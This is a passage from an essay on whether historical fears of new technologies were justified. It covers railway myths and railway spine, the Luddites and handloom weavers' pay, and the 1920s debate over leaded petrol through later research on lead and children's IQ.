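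Lardner's worst mistake about safety made a machine look less dangerous than it was. In the 1840s, a locomotive builder paid him to investigate a fatal boiler explosion at Reading, Pennsylvania. He blamed lightning, and the coroner's jury believed him. A committee of the Franklin Institute pointed out that there had been no lightning at the time and that the engine had faulty pumps and a badly designed water gauge.

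### The flying uterus and the Ohio schoolhouse

Mental Floss' *Early Trains Were Thought to Make Women's Uteruses Fly Out* takes its title from a remark by the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, who told the *Wall Street Journal* that critics of early trains thought women's bodies were not designed to travel at 50 miles per hour and feared that their uteruses would fly out. The article gives no earlier source for the claim.

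Contributors to an internet forum discussion titled *Women Traveling at 60mph Will See Their Uterus Fly Out?* looked for a nineteenth-century source for the claim. The closest they found was a passage in the *New England Medical Gazette* warning that a woman who began a sea voyage or a rail journey the day before her period was due might suffer "some form of uterine flexion or dislocation". The warning was medically wrong, but it attributed the danger to the timing of the journey and applied to ships as much as to trains. Unless someone finds an older source, there is no reason to think that anyone in the nineteenth century feared that a train's speed would make a woman's uterus fly out.

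The Brookings essay *History's message about regulating AI* repeats the story that an Ohio school board called the steam railway "a device of Satan to lead immortal souls to hell". Its notes cite only modern books. Older versions trace the story to Alexander Wells, an elderly resident of Wellsville, Ohio. A newspaper reported that he owned a copy of the board's statement, which the school board of Lancaster, Ohio, had supposedly issued in 1828 to stop a group of young men from debating railways in the schoolhouse.

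Wells told a milder version in a speech quoted in Wiseman's *Pioneer Period and Pioneer People of Fairfield Co., Ohio* (1901). In his version, a dozen "solid men of the neighborhood" sent the debating society a note saying that "such things as railroads are impossibilities, and are impious". Wells mentioned neither a school board nor Satan. Wiseman complains that Wells slandered Lancaster. According to Wiseman, the incident happened in Clark County, and Wells took it from Hervey Scott's *A Complete History of Fairfield County, Ohio*.

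In his 1877 book, Scott says he was born in western Ohio, where Clark County is, so he may have been recalling something from his youth. If Wiseman is right, the story depends on one man's memory, printed almost fifty years after the event. The story kept changing afterwards. The version in Time's *Religion* column, taken from a church editor's "old document", condemns "railroads and telegraphs", although Samuel Morse did not open his first telegraph line until 1844. Some neighbours may well have refused to lend a schoolroom, but there is no good evidence for the words about Satan.

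### Deaths and injuries on the line

The injured statesman in Lardner's book was almost certainly William Huskisson, a member of Parliament. A locomotive ran him over and fatally injured him at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway on 15 September 1830. The train had no brakes or whistle, according to American Heritage's *Railway Neurosis and the Birth of Psychotherapy*.

Anyone who feared railways after that had evidence. In 1851, nine people died when trains collided in the Sutton Tunnel in Cheshire, where no signals protected a train from the one behind it. Grant's *The rise and fall of railway spine* reports that by 1864, British railways were killing 36 people a year and injuring 700. In 1873, a train in Rhode Island ran at full speed into a gap where a flood had washed out a bridge. Three coaches smashed together, and the coal stoves and oil lamps set them alight.

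These are totals, but as with the steamboats, a passenger would want to know the risk per mile. American Heritage says that shipwrecks, building accidents and overturned carriages killed many more people than train crashes did, though it gives no figures. If so, newspaper readers who feared trains more than carriages may have misjudged which was more dangerous.

Railway workers faced a much greater danger. In 1889, one in every 117 American trainmen died in an accident and one in 12 was injured. At those rates, a trainman who worked for ten years had about an 8% chance of being killed and a more than 50% chance of being injured at least once. In 1893 Congress required air brakes and automatic couplers, which joined cars without a man having to stand between them.

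### Railway spine

Some passengers who seemed unhurt after a crash fell ill days or weeks later. They slept badly, dreamed of collisions, trembled, lost their memory or became partly paralysed. Charles Dickens was in a crash at Staplehurst in 1865, and his letters describe anxiety and a dread of trains that never entirely left him. When such passengers sued the railway companies, courts had to decide whether an injury nobody could see was real.

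Frederic Skey, a London surgeon, thought many of these claims were suspect. In an 1857 lecture he described a man who was claiming compensation for "concussion of the brain and spine" after being hit by a baggage cart, but who had since gone snipe shooting and rowed in rough seas. Skey testified against him, but the man still won £2,000.

In 1866 another surgeon, John Eric Erichsen, published a book defending the patients. He argued that a violent jolt could damage the spinal cord too finely to see, a condition people called "railway spine". He compared the injury to a dropped watch, because a watchmaker had told him that when the glass stays intact, the works have usually stopped. To show that the condition was older than railways, he cited a French count whose carriage rolled down an embankment in 1766. The count seemed unhurt, but his health failed over the next four years and he died.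 Erichsen's theory was very hard to refute because no one could examine a living patient's spinal cord.

Herbert Page, a railway company's surgeon, proposed in 1885 that fright alone could produce all the symptoms. He described a railwayman who had collapsed believing that a train had run over his foot, when the wheel had only sliced off the heel of his boot. Ten years later the American neurologist Francis Dercum published autopsies of two patients who had been ill for years. Under the microscope he found no definite damage to the brain or spinal cord. Two autopsies cannot rule out a physical injury in every patient, but Erichsen's theory predicted damage in cases like these.

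The railways had a financial interest in Page's view. American Heritage reports that they lost almost 70% of the railway-spine cases brought against them, and they expected to pay less if the trouble was only "distress of mind". Their doctors became early supporters of psychotherapy partly for this reason. As with James Watt's objections to high-pressure steam, the motive did not make the argument wrong. Page was probably closer to the truth than Erichsen.

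People could also have checked their suspicion of fraud against the numbers. In 1889, Germany began to allow pensions for nervous illness after workplace accidents, and its doctors argued for decades about whether the claimants were pretending. Brunner notes in *Trauma in Court* that most estimates put these claims at no more than 2% of all accident claims, and that a 1900 survey of one industry put them below 1%. Even if every one had been fraudulent, the cost would have been small compared with that of ordinary injuries. Some doctors thought the hope of a pension kept people ill, while others blamed the frightening legal process of getting one.

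Erichsen was right to warn that a railway crash could disable someone without leaving a visible wound, a condition many doctors now recognise as post-traumatic stress disorder. He was probably wrong to blame the spine, and that mistake makes it easy to dismiss "railway spine" as a silly Victorian idea.

### Speed, breathing and "railway madmen"

People also worried that railway travel was harmful even without accidents. By 1858, some suspected that the speed of express trains had "an injurious effect upon the mind", according to Scientific American's *Wear of the System by Railway Traveling*. The article describes how Edward Smith, a physician at a London chest hospital, studied the effects of train travel on the body. He rode repeatedly in all three classes of carriage and on the engine, and used a spirometer to measure how much air he breathed. He reasoned that the harder the body worked,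 the more air it would need.

Smith carried out 73 series of experiments. Compared with sitting still, he breathed about 2.5 litres more air per minute in first class, 3.3 litres more in second class and 4.1 litres more on the engine. Five hours in a first-class carriage tired him about as much as six hours of sitting quietly at home. His breathing depended on how much the carriage shook him, so he breathed hardest at 30 to 40 miles per hour rather than at the top speed of 55. An hour on the road in a private carriage was more tiring than an hour on the train.

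Smith's breathing measurements were good evidence against the idea that speed exhausted the body, although he seems to have been his own main subject. They would also have reassured anyone who did fear suffocation, but they did not test the suspicion about the mind.

In the 1860s and 1870s British newspapers ran stories about "railway madmen", passengers who became violent in a closed compartment. The danger to other passengers was real, because most carriages had no corridor and nobody could leave while the train was moving. But a handful of reports could not show that trains caused the breakdowns, because some of the millions of people who travelled by rail would have had one that day wherever they were. Testing whether trains were to blame would have meant comparing the rate of breakdowns among travellers with the rate among similar people who stayed at home.

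### Lists of funny fears

A collection of laughable past fears about new technologies can't be used to estimate how often such fears are wrong. Nobody laughs at a warning of deaths that then happened, so the ten most laughable fears would all be mistaken whether half or 99% of all past fears had been wrong. A list of funny railway fears will include the Bavarian doctors and leave out the American trainmen, who had very good reason to be afraid.

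Retelling makes the lists even less reliable, because people prefer to repeat the funnier version. As the Ohio story was retold, a dozen neighbours became a school board and an impious subject became a device of Satan. Often the person who supposedly held the fear is unnamed. In a well-known anecdote, a lord asks the railway engineer George Stephenson what would happen if a cow got in the way of his engine, and Stephenson answers that it would be bad for the cow. In a passage reproduced on The Victorian Web, the Victorian novelist Charles Reade could not say who had asked the question and called him "Lord Noodle, or Lord Doodle".

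Even a source from the right year may not show what people believed. Futility Closet (2013) reprints an item from an Indiana newspaper of July 1830 in which a canal stockholder objects that railways will "set the whole world a-gadding". He says apprentices will run off to Ohio every Saturday to see their sweethearts, and honest people will become liars because they have lost their sense of distance. The newspaper is real, but the item reads like a joke at the expense of canal owners, so it is poor evidence that any of them had these fears.

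An old fear is useful as evidence if a named person voiced it sincerely at the time and gave reasons that others could check. Lardner's worry about the tunnel and Erichsen's theory of the spine both come close to this. Both men were wrong about something important, but each had identified a real way trains could hurt people.

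## The power loom and the handloom weavers

Boilers and trains could injure people, but the Luddites feared that machines would take away their living. They were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. "Luddite" is now an insult for someone who dislikes new technology. Workers today are far richer than the Luddites were, but that is little evidence of whether the Luddites were right to fear for their own pay, though people often cite their case as proof that workers need not fear machines.

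### Who broke which machines

| Workers | Main area | Machines they attacked | Main grievance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework knitters | Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire, Leicestershire | Wide stocking frames | Low piece rates, shoddy goods and untrained workers |
| Croppers | West Riding of Yorkshire | Gig mills and shearing frames | Machines that did their skilled work |
| Cotton weavers | Lancashire and Cheshire | Steam-powered looms | Falling pay and dear food |

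The framework knitters already worked on machines. According to *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004), they objected to wide frames that produced cheap material to be cut and sewn into stockings, instead of stockings knitted in one piece. They also objected to "colts", workers who had not completed the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. They wanted the hosiers, the merchants who employed them, to restore earlier rates of pay.

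A Nottingham magistrate explained the attacks in a letter of February 1812, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*. A fifth of the knitters in many places had been out of work, so some hosiers had offered them work at reduced prices and undersold the hosiers who paid more. The magistrate thought the main motive was resentment of the hosiers who paid less. The frame breakers seldom took other property, and when one of them took some cloth, it was returned the next day.

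The Luddites were not always careful about whose frames they broke. In January 1812 masked men broke five frames at George Ball's workshop near Nottingham, although his workers signed a statement that he paid the full price. Russell (1906), in *The Luddites*, prints a letter threatening to burn down the houses of people who made the cheap goods, and reports that the attackers had destroyed 624 frames by the end of February 1812. Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire Framework Knitters*, argues that the movement there was much less moderate than earlier historians had thought, and about more than wages and working conditions.

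The Yorkshire croppers had a more direct grievance against machinery. They trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds, and a shearing frame let less skilled workers do the same job, though not as well. In March 1812, at least thirty men with blackened or disguised faces entered a cloth dresser's house at Linthwaite and broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine. Their leader threatened to blow up the premises if they found machinery there again. Some croppers later murdered a mill owner. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

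In Lancashire the machines stood in large factories, so attackers needed a crowd. Their raids often coincided with food riots. History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur* includes an old account of rioters burning a mill at West Houghton while the soldiers were away.

Machines were only part of the trouble in all three regions. Britain was at war with Napoleonic France, trade restrictions had closed foreign markets, and food was expensive. In 1808, weavers at Royton near Manchester issued a handbill blaming their distress on the war. Binfield attributes the end of the attacks to spies and soldiers, but also to the lifting of the trade restrictions, cheaper food and some concessions on wages.

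### What happened to the weavers' pay

Cotton workers had rioted against spinning machines in 1779, but the machines soon created work for weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795, and all the cheap yarn had to be woven. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so many former spinners took it up. Between about 1780 and 1800, handloom weavers could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

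*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes what happened next, drawing mostly on figures that the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910. There were 12 pence (d) in a shilling (s) and 20 shillings in a pound.

| Year | Power looms | Handloom weavers | Handloom weaver's average weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | Very few | 184,000 | 20s |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 240,000 | 8s 3d |
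| 1830–33 | At least 100,000 by 1833 | 240,000 in 1831, 213,000 in 1833 | 6s 3d in 1830 |

Prices changed too, but not enough to make up for this. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's income could buy. On average, that income bought 63% less in 1818–25 than in 1797–1804. Weavers were petitioning Parliament for help and may have exaggerated, but witnesses with no sympathy for them also described the decline.

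A power loom could reduce the pay of weavers who had never seen one. The economist David Ricardo explained in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* that once a machine is in general use, competition makes the price of its product "sink to its cost of production". Buyers will not pay more for hand-woven cloth than for the same cloth from a factory, so handloom weavers have to match the factory's price.

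Suppose a hand weaver makes four pieces of cloth a week and is paid 5 shillings for weaving each, or 20 shillings in all. A factory then starts weaving pieces for 2 shillings each, including the cost of the machine. Merchants will now offer the hand weaver only 2 shillings a piece, so the same week's work brings in 8 shillings. He could work longer and make six pieces for 12 shillings, but if every weaver did this, the extra cloth would push the price down further.

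This mechanism grew stronger as the machines improved. In the first decade of the nineteenth century, a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. By the mid-1820s it was up to 7.5 times as fast, and a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

But a cheap process sets the price only when it can supply a large part of the market. About 85% of the fall in pay between 1806 and 1830 had happened by 1820. Even at the speeds of the mid-1820s, the 2,400 power looms of 1813 would have replaced only 18,000 of the 212,000 hand weavers working then. Yet the weekly earnings of a typical weaving family near Colne in Lancashire fell from 52 shillings in 1814 to about 27 in 1816. Acemoglu and Johnson link the collapse in pay to the power loom, but their figures suggest that the loom did not cause most of the early fall. The war and the crowding of new workers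 into an easy trade probably mattered more.

The weavers who attacked steam looms in 1812 were therefore probably wrong about why their pay had already fallen, but they were right that the machines would ruin their trade. The Colne family's earnings fell from 23 shillings in 1820 to 12 in 1833. The number of handloom weavers then fell from 135,000 in 1839 to 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862.

Cotton factories employed 452,000 people by 1862, far more than handloom weaving ever had. But in the 1810s the factories were growing too slowly to take on most weavers, and their owners preferred to hire women and children, whom they could pay less. The average factory wage was also only about 10 shillings a week in both 1806 and 1820. Some weavers stayed at their looms because they hated factory discipline. At home they could choose their own hours and work alongside their families.

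### Engels' pause

Allen (2009) argues in *Engels' pause* that wages in the rest of the economy were barely rising, which would have made it harder for displaced weavers to find better-paid work. He named this pause in wage growth after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of English workers amid growing wealth. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but the average real wage (what a wage could buy) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

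| Years | Growth in output per worker, per year | Growth in real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The gains went mainly to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. Their share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the mid-nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about 50%.

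Allen built a mathematical model of the economy to explain both the pause and its end. New inventions made capital more valuable, so profits rose. Capitalists invested part of their profits in more machines, buildings and railways. By about 1850 there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with output. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared, because there were fewer new workers to equip. When he held technical progress at its earlier rate, neither inequality nor output per worker rose.

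The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes the pause. He calculates that real wages rose 51% between 1815 and 1851, compared with 25% in Allen's figures. The two largely agree on how much money workers earned but disagree about prices, especially the price of bread. Clark inferred bread prices from the price of wheat because he suspected that the quality of bread had declined. Allen used recorded prices for a loaf whose quality was fixed by law, which seems the more direct evidence. Clark also thinks that output per person grew only 29% between 1760 and 1860, while the estimate closest to Allen's is 73%. If Clark is right about both wages and output, workers gained more than anyone else.

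Allen replies that even Clark's wage figures, combined with the usual estimates of output, show a pause, though a milder one. The length and depth of the pause are therefore less certain than the table suggests. The dispute matters much less for the handloom weavers, whose real pay collapsed whichever price index one uses.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo at first expected machines to benefit everyone. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". He thought that if a machine put stocking makers out of work, their employer would use the money saved to hire people to make something else.

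He withdrew this view in a chapter that he added to his book in 1821. The workers' belief that machinery often harmed them, he now wrote, "is not founded on prejudice and error". His example was a capitalist with £20,000:

1. At first, £7,000 is in buildings and tools, and £13,000 pays workers. They produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000.
2. The next year, half of the workers build a machine worth £7,500. The others produce goods worth £7,500.
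3. The capitalist spends his usual £2,000 of profit. He still has £20,000 of capital, but only £5,500 of it is available to pay workers.

The capitalist is no poorer, and he will buy the machine if it keeps earning him £2,000 a year. But he can now pay for less than half as much labour. Ricardo added that cheaper goods would help capitalists save and invest more, which could eventually restore the lost jobs.

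Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument from the writer John Barton in 1817. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined a committee on poor relief. That August, troops violently broke up a huge demonstration for political reform in Manchester, where many handloom weavers were angry about their pay. This evidence is circumstantial. Ricardo's chapter mentions neither power looms nor handloom weavers, and he may simply have come to accept Barton's argument.

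In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the economist Nassau Senior argued that machinery could lower the general rate of wages in only two cases. One was Ricardo's example, in which workers build machines instead of making goods that workers consume. In the other, the machine itself uses up more of those goods than it produces, as a horse might by eating grain. Senior's claim concerned wages in general, so it could be true even while machinery was ruining one trade.

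Acemoglu and Johnson explain why similar inventions can help one group of workers and hurt another. Employers decide how much to pay for another worker based on how much that worker would add, which may be very little in a highly automated factory even if output per worker is high. Wages tend to rise if machines also create new tasks for people, or if related trades need more workers. Cheap yarn had created a boom in weaving, but weavers displaced by the power loom had no comparable trade to move into. New tasks became common only with the railways and heavy industry, mostly after 1850. Workers also had little power to demand a share of the profits, since they could not legally bargain as a group and fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832. Acemoglu and Johnson expect the effect of AI on wages to depend on similar conditions.

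### Whose harm, and over what period

A weaver who was 20 in 1806 was 54 by 1840, when wages began to keep up with output. The fear that power looms would impoverish handloom weavers during their working lives proved correct. It was also well founded by 1812, because the machines existed and it was clear how they would undercut hand weaving. The fear that machinery would make British workers permanently poorer was a false alarm. Whether the Luddites' fears were unfounded therefore depends on which workers are meant and by what date they should have been better off.

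In a handbill that circulated in Manchester in March 1812, "An Old Weaver" argued that cheap cloth would increase sales and create jobs. The writer compared the rioters to ferrymen protesting against a new bridge and asked, "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" The writer was right that machinery would increase employment in cotton. But the "few" included more than 200,000 handloom weavers, about twice the number of people who worked in all the cotton factories.

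The case is still strong that stopping the machines would have done more harm than good. Ricardo himself warned that if Britain discouraged machinery, capital would move abroad and British workers would lose even the jobs that the machines left them. Cotton goods made up 42% of British exports in 1814–16, so foreign factories with power looms could eventually have ruined the hand weavers anyway. Later generations would also have earned less, by about 15% in any given year from 1860 to 1900 if a ban had delayed that period's wage growth by ten years. That figure is probably too high for a ban on power looms alone, since many other inventions contributed to the growth.

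Compensating the weavers might have cost much less than banning the loom. Raising the pay of all 240,000 from 8s 3d back to 20s a week in 1820 would have cost about £7.3 million a year, or roughly 3% of national income. The cost could have been higher, because the higher pay would have attracted more people into a declining trade. A smaller payment that ended after some years would have reduced this problem, but Parliament was unlikely to approve one, since it had rejected a bill to guarantee weavers a minimum wage in 1808.

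## The warnings against leaded petrol

The harm from leaded petrol was much harder to notice than a handloom weaver's loss in pay, because it came mostly as small losses of health and intelligence spread over whole populations. A government chemist warned about the fuel in 1922, before it went on sale, but the United States did not start to remove the lead until the 1970s.

### Why lead went into petrol

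A petrol engine compresses fuel and air, then lights the mixture with a spark. Compressing the mixture more gets more work out of the fuel, but it made much of the petrol of the 1920s burn too suddenly. This "knock", named for its sound, could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, who led research at General Motors, described his search for a remedy in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Iodine and aniline both stopped the knock, but neither was available in large enough quantities. On 9 December 1921, according to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* (2021), his laboratory tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in petrol. One part in 1,300 was enough to stop the knock.

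At first the lead left deposits on the spark plugs, so the researchers added a bromine compound that carried it out through the exhaust. Putting lead into the air was therefore part of the design. Kettering expected cars built for the new fuel to go at least 50% further on a gallon. Americans were about to burn 12 billion gallons in 1925, so if every car had improved that much, they would have saved about 4 billion gallons a year.

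Lead was the most common industrial poison, and doctors already knew that it caused stomach pains, paralysis and sometimes insanity in painters, typesetters and other workers. They also knew that it built up in the bones, so small daily doses could eventually make a person ill.

In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the Public Health Service, warned a superior that leaded petrol could be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) cites his memo from the National Archives. The head of the division that might have run experiments objected that they could take a year, and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about safety, Thomas Midgley, Kettering's colleague, admitted they had no experimental data but thought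 the average street would have too little lead to detect. The fuel went on sale on 1 February 1923.

### The deaths of 1924

In late October 1924, five men died and 35 others fell seriously ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey where 49 people worked with tetraethyl lead. Some hallucinated and became violent. Other workers had already died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. One building at Deepwater became known as "the House of the Butterflies" because workers snatched at imaginary insects. By May 1925, estimates of total deaths ranged from 11 to 15.

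New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. But the men who died had handled the concentrated liquid, so their deaths did not show that exhaust endangered drivers or pedestrians. Manufacturers could make the plants safer with closed machinery and better ventilation, but these measures would not reduce the public's exposure to exhaust.

The government's evidence about exhaust came from the Bureau of Mines, which was exposing animals to it with money from General Motors. According to Rosner and Markowitz, the first contract, in 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. A revision in June 1924 gave the company the right to comment before publication, and two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, obtained the right to approve what was published. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case the newspapers saw them.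 The day after the fifth man died, the Bureau announced that it had found no danger to the public.

### The conference of 1925

Critics did not trust this result, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Ethyl had suspended sales about two weeks earlier.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had helped to develop gas masks during the war. He and a colleague had measured about 1 part of carbon monoxide in 10,000 parts of air on busy New York streets. From the composition of the fuel, he calculated that a car would emit about 1 milligram of lead with every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide. Someone on such a street for ten hours would therefore take in:

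- Air: about 4,500 litres
- Carbon monoxide: 4,500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.45 litres
- Lead: 0.45 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.56 milligrams

Henderson rounded this to half a milligram. The toxicologist Kobert had estimated that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause distinct poisoning. Henderson assumed heavy traffic in which every car used the fuel, and he admitted that some of the lead would stay in the silencer. Even so, his concern was well founded, because he had described a mechanism and put numbers on it. He also predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

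Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that treating all American petrol would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year. The Bureau's own researcher reported that the dust in his test chamber was 10% lead. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial poisons, urged chemists to look for a substitute. She pointed out that Britain had replaced a toxic varnish on its fighter planes during the war after only 12 deaths.

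On the other side, Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said it would be a blunder to abandon it because of fears. Health officers also had reassuring reports. In Detroit, investigators interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the additive for an average of 11 months and found no illness they could blame on it. Eleven Ohio cities also reported no cases. Emery Hayhurst, who presented the Ohio replies, was a respected state health expert, but Rosner and Markowitz found that he was also a consultant to Ethyl and had written an unsigned editorial defending the fuel in the *American Journal of Public Health*.

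Whatever Hayhurst's motives, these surveys were weak evidence. Failing to find harm is evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found any harm that existed. Henderson thought that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would miss a mild case of poisoning by inhaled lead. If he was even roughly right, city health officers who were asked whether they had heard of any cases would have given the same answer whether or not the fuel was harmful.

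### Seven months, 252 men

The conference asked for a publicly funded committee of independent experts to report by January 1926 if possible. The committee's study appears in the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). The investigators examined 252 men, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages still had supplies of the additive. Clark, who had raised the alarm in 1922, helped run the chemical tests. The doctors and laboratory staff did not know which men had used leaded petrol.

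The most useful test measured lead in the men's faeces, which the chemists burned to ash. The last column of the table comes from the Surgeon General's committee (1926).

| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
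| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 83% |

Blood tests gave similar results. The blood of the drivers who used leaded petrol looked no different from that of the other drivers, while the garage workers who handled the petrol seemed to be storing a little more lead. Nobody in either group had recognisable lead poisoning.

This was a careful study for its time, but it could not have detected most of the harm that people later attributed to leaded petrol. It included only men fit enough to work, not children, and did not measure intelligence. Half of the exposed men had used the fuel for about two years or less. The sample was also small. If a disease strikes a fraction r of people within two years, the chance of seeing no cases among the 134 exposed men is (1 − r)¹³⁴. This is 26% if r is 1%, and about 5% if r is 2.2%.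 A labour campaigner at the conference had counted roughly 750,000 Americans who drove for a living or worked in garages and filling stations. A rate of 2.2% among them would have meant more than 16,000 cases.

The committee knew about many of these limits. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided there were proper regulations, but it warned that longer use might cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". It said the investigation must not lapse and asked for money from Congress to continue it.

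### Kehoe's rule

Rosner and Markowitz report that the government never carried out this follow-up. Ethyl and scientists it employed did the later studies instead. The most important of these scientists was Robert Kehoe, a physiologist in Cincinnati who had looked after workers at the Dayton plant. He argued that since there was no sign of immediate danger, industry should pay for further research, under the supervision of the Public Health Service.

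At the 1925 conference, Kehoe said the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public, but that nobody should discard such a valuable product "on the basis of opinions". His rule put the burden of proof on the critics. Henderson instead wanted to require the seller to prove a substance harmless before putting it into general use.

Henderson's rule, taken literally, cannot be satisfied, because no study can rule out every small or delayed harm. Kehoe's rule, though it sounds more reasonable, protects the public only if someone is looking for the harm with methods that could find it. David Edsall of Harvard told the conference that researchers could learn how serious the danger was only by studying large numbers of people living where the fuel was in general use. The public would therefore have to be exposed before the proof could exist,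 and the company that profited from the fuel would then pay for the search for harm.

Kehoe also had a theory that made the proof harder to recognise. In 1925 he tested men in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had ever sold leaded petrol, and found lead in their excreta too. Edsall and Aub suspected a laboratory error. Kehoe came to believe that lead was a natural part of the human body, that people excreted it about as fast as they took it in, and that it did no harm below a certain level in the blood. He later found lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery.

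One of Kehoe's own experiments suggests another explanation. He put leaded petrol on the skin of some guinea pigs and left others untreated, but when he analysed the bodies, both groups contained about the same amount of lead. He told the conference that dust from old cans of the additive had blown around the room and completely spoiled the experiment. People in Columbus had also been exposed to lead all their lives, from paint, pipes and dust, so they were not a clean comparison group either. Comparing one contaminated group with another can make a poison look harmless.

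Kovarik estimates in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (2005) that 90% of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976. For most of that time, Kehoe's laboratory was the main authority on whether leaded petrol was safe.

### Clair Patterson and natural lead

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had used lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth. The work was so sensitive to stray lead that he had to build an unusually clean laboratory, and he began to wonder where the contamination came from.

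In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), Patterson used the amounts of lead in rocks, soil, water and living things to estimate how much people would have absorbed before industry. He concluded that a typical American's body contained about 200 milligrams of lead, compared with a natural amount of about 2. Typical blood had about 25 micrograms per decilitre, compared with a natural level of about 0.25. Doctors of the time expected obvious poisoning at roughly 50 to 80. By Patterson's estimate, the typical level, which Kehoe had treated as normal and therefore safe, was a hundred times the natural level and not very far below the level that made people visibly ill.

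Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal. He called Patterson woefully ignorant of biology but recommended publication so that everyone could see his faults, according to a 1998 history of their dispute by the environmental scientist Jerome Nriagu. Some criticism was fair, because Patterson had inferred the natural level without measuring it in anyone, and a high level of lead is not itself a disease. But he soon had more direct evidence that the contamination was new. In 1969 he and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had risen more than 200-fold since 800 BC, with the steepest rise after 1940. A decade later, he and others found hundreds of times less lead in ancient Peruvian bones than in modern ones.

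Patterson lost funding from the American Petroleum Institute and the Public Health Service after he spoke out. In 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air, although he was probably the world's best analyst of it.

### Herbert Needleman and the children's teeth

Patterson had not shown that ordinary amounts of lead did any damage. Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, looked for signs of damage in how children performed at school. Lead in blood mostly reflects recent exposure, but teeth store it for years, so he collected baby teeth from 2,335 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston.

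Needleman and colleagues published the results in 1979 as *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels*. They gave detailed tests to 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth and 100 with low levels, none of whom had obvious symptoms. After adjusting for factors such as parents' intelligence and mothers' education, they found average IQs of 102.1 in the high-lead group and 106.6 in the low-lead group. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, had also rated more than 2,000 children. The more lead a child's tooth contained, the more likely the teacher was to describe the child as distractible or disorganised.

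A doctor examining a single child could not have detected a gap of 4.5 IQ points or identified lead as the cause. Across a population, however, lowering everyone's score by 4.5 points would nearly double the share below 70, from about 2.3% to about 4.5%, assuming scores follow the usual bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

Critics argued that the researchers had tested only a small part of their sample, and that poverty might explain both the lead and the lower scores. The objections were reasonable, and an expert panel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at first found the study inconclusive. Further analyses persuaded the agency that the result held up. In 1991 two psychologists, Claire Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Both had been defence witnesses in a lawsuit over lead pollution in which he was on the other side.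 Investigators found errors in how he had reported his selection of children but cleared him of misconduct.

Better evidence came from studies that followed children from infancy. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven of these studies, covering 1,333 children. As blood lead rose from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre, IQ fell by an estimated 6.9 points, and more than half of that loss occurred below 10 micrograms. The result contradicts Kehoe's belief that lead was safe at levels near those he considered normal.

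### The phase-out and the damage

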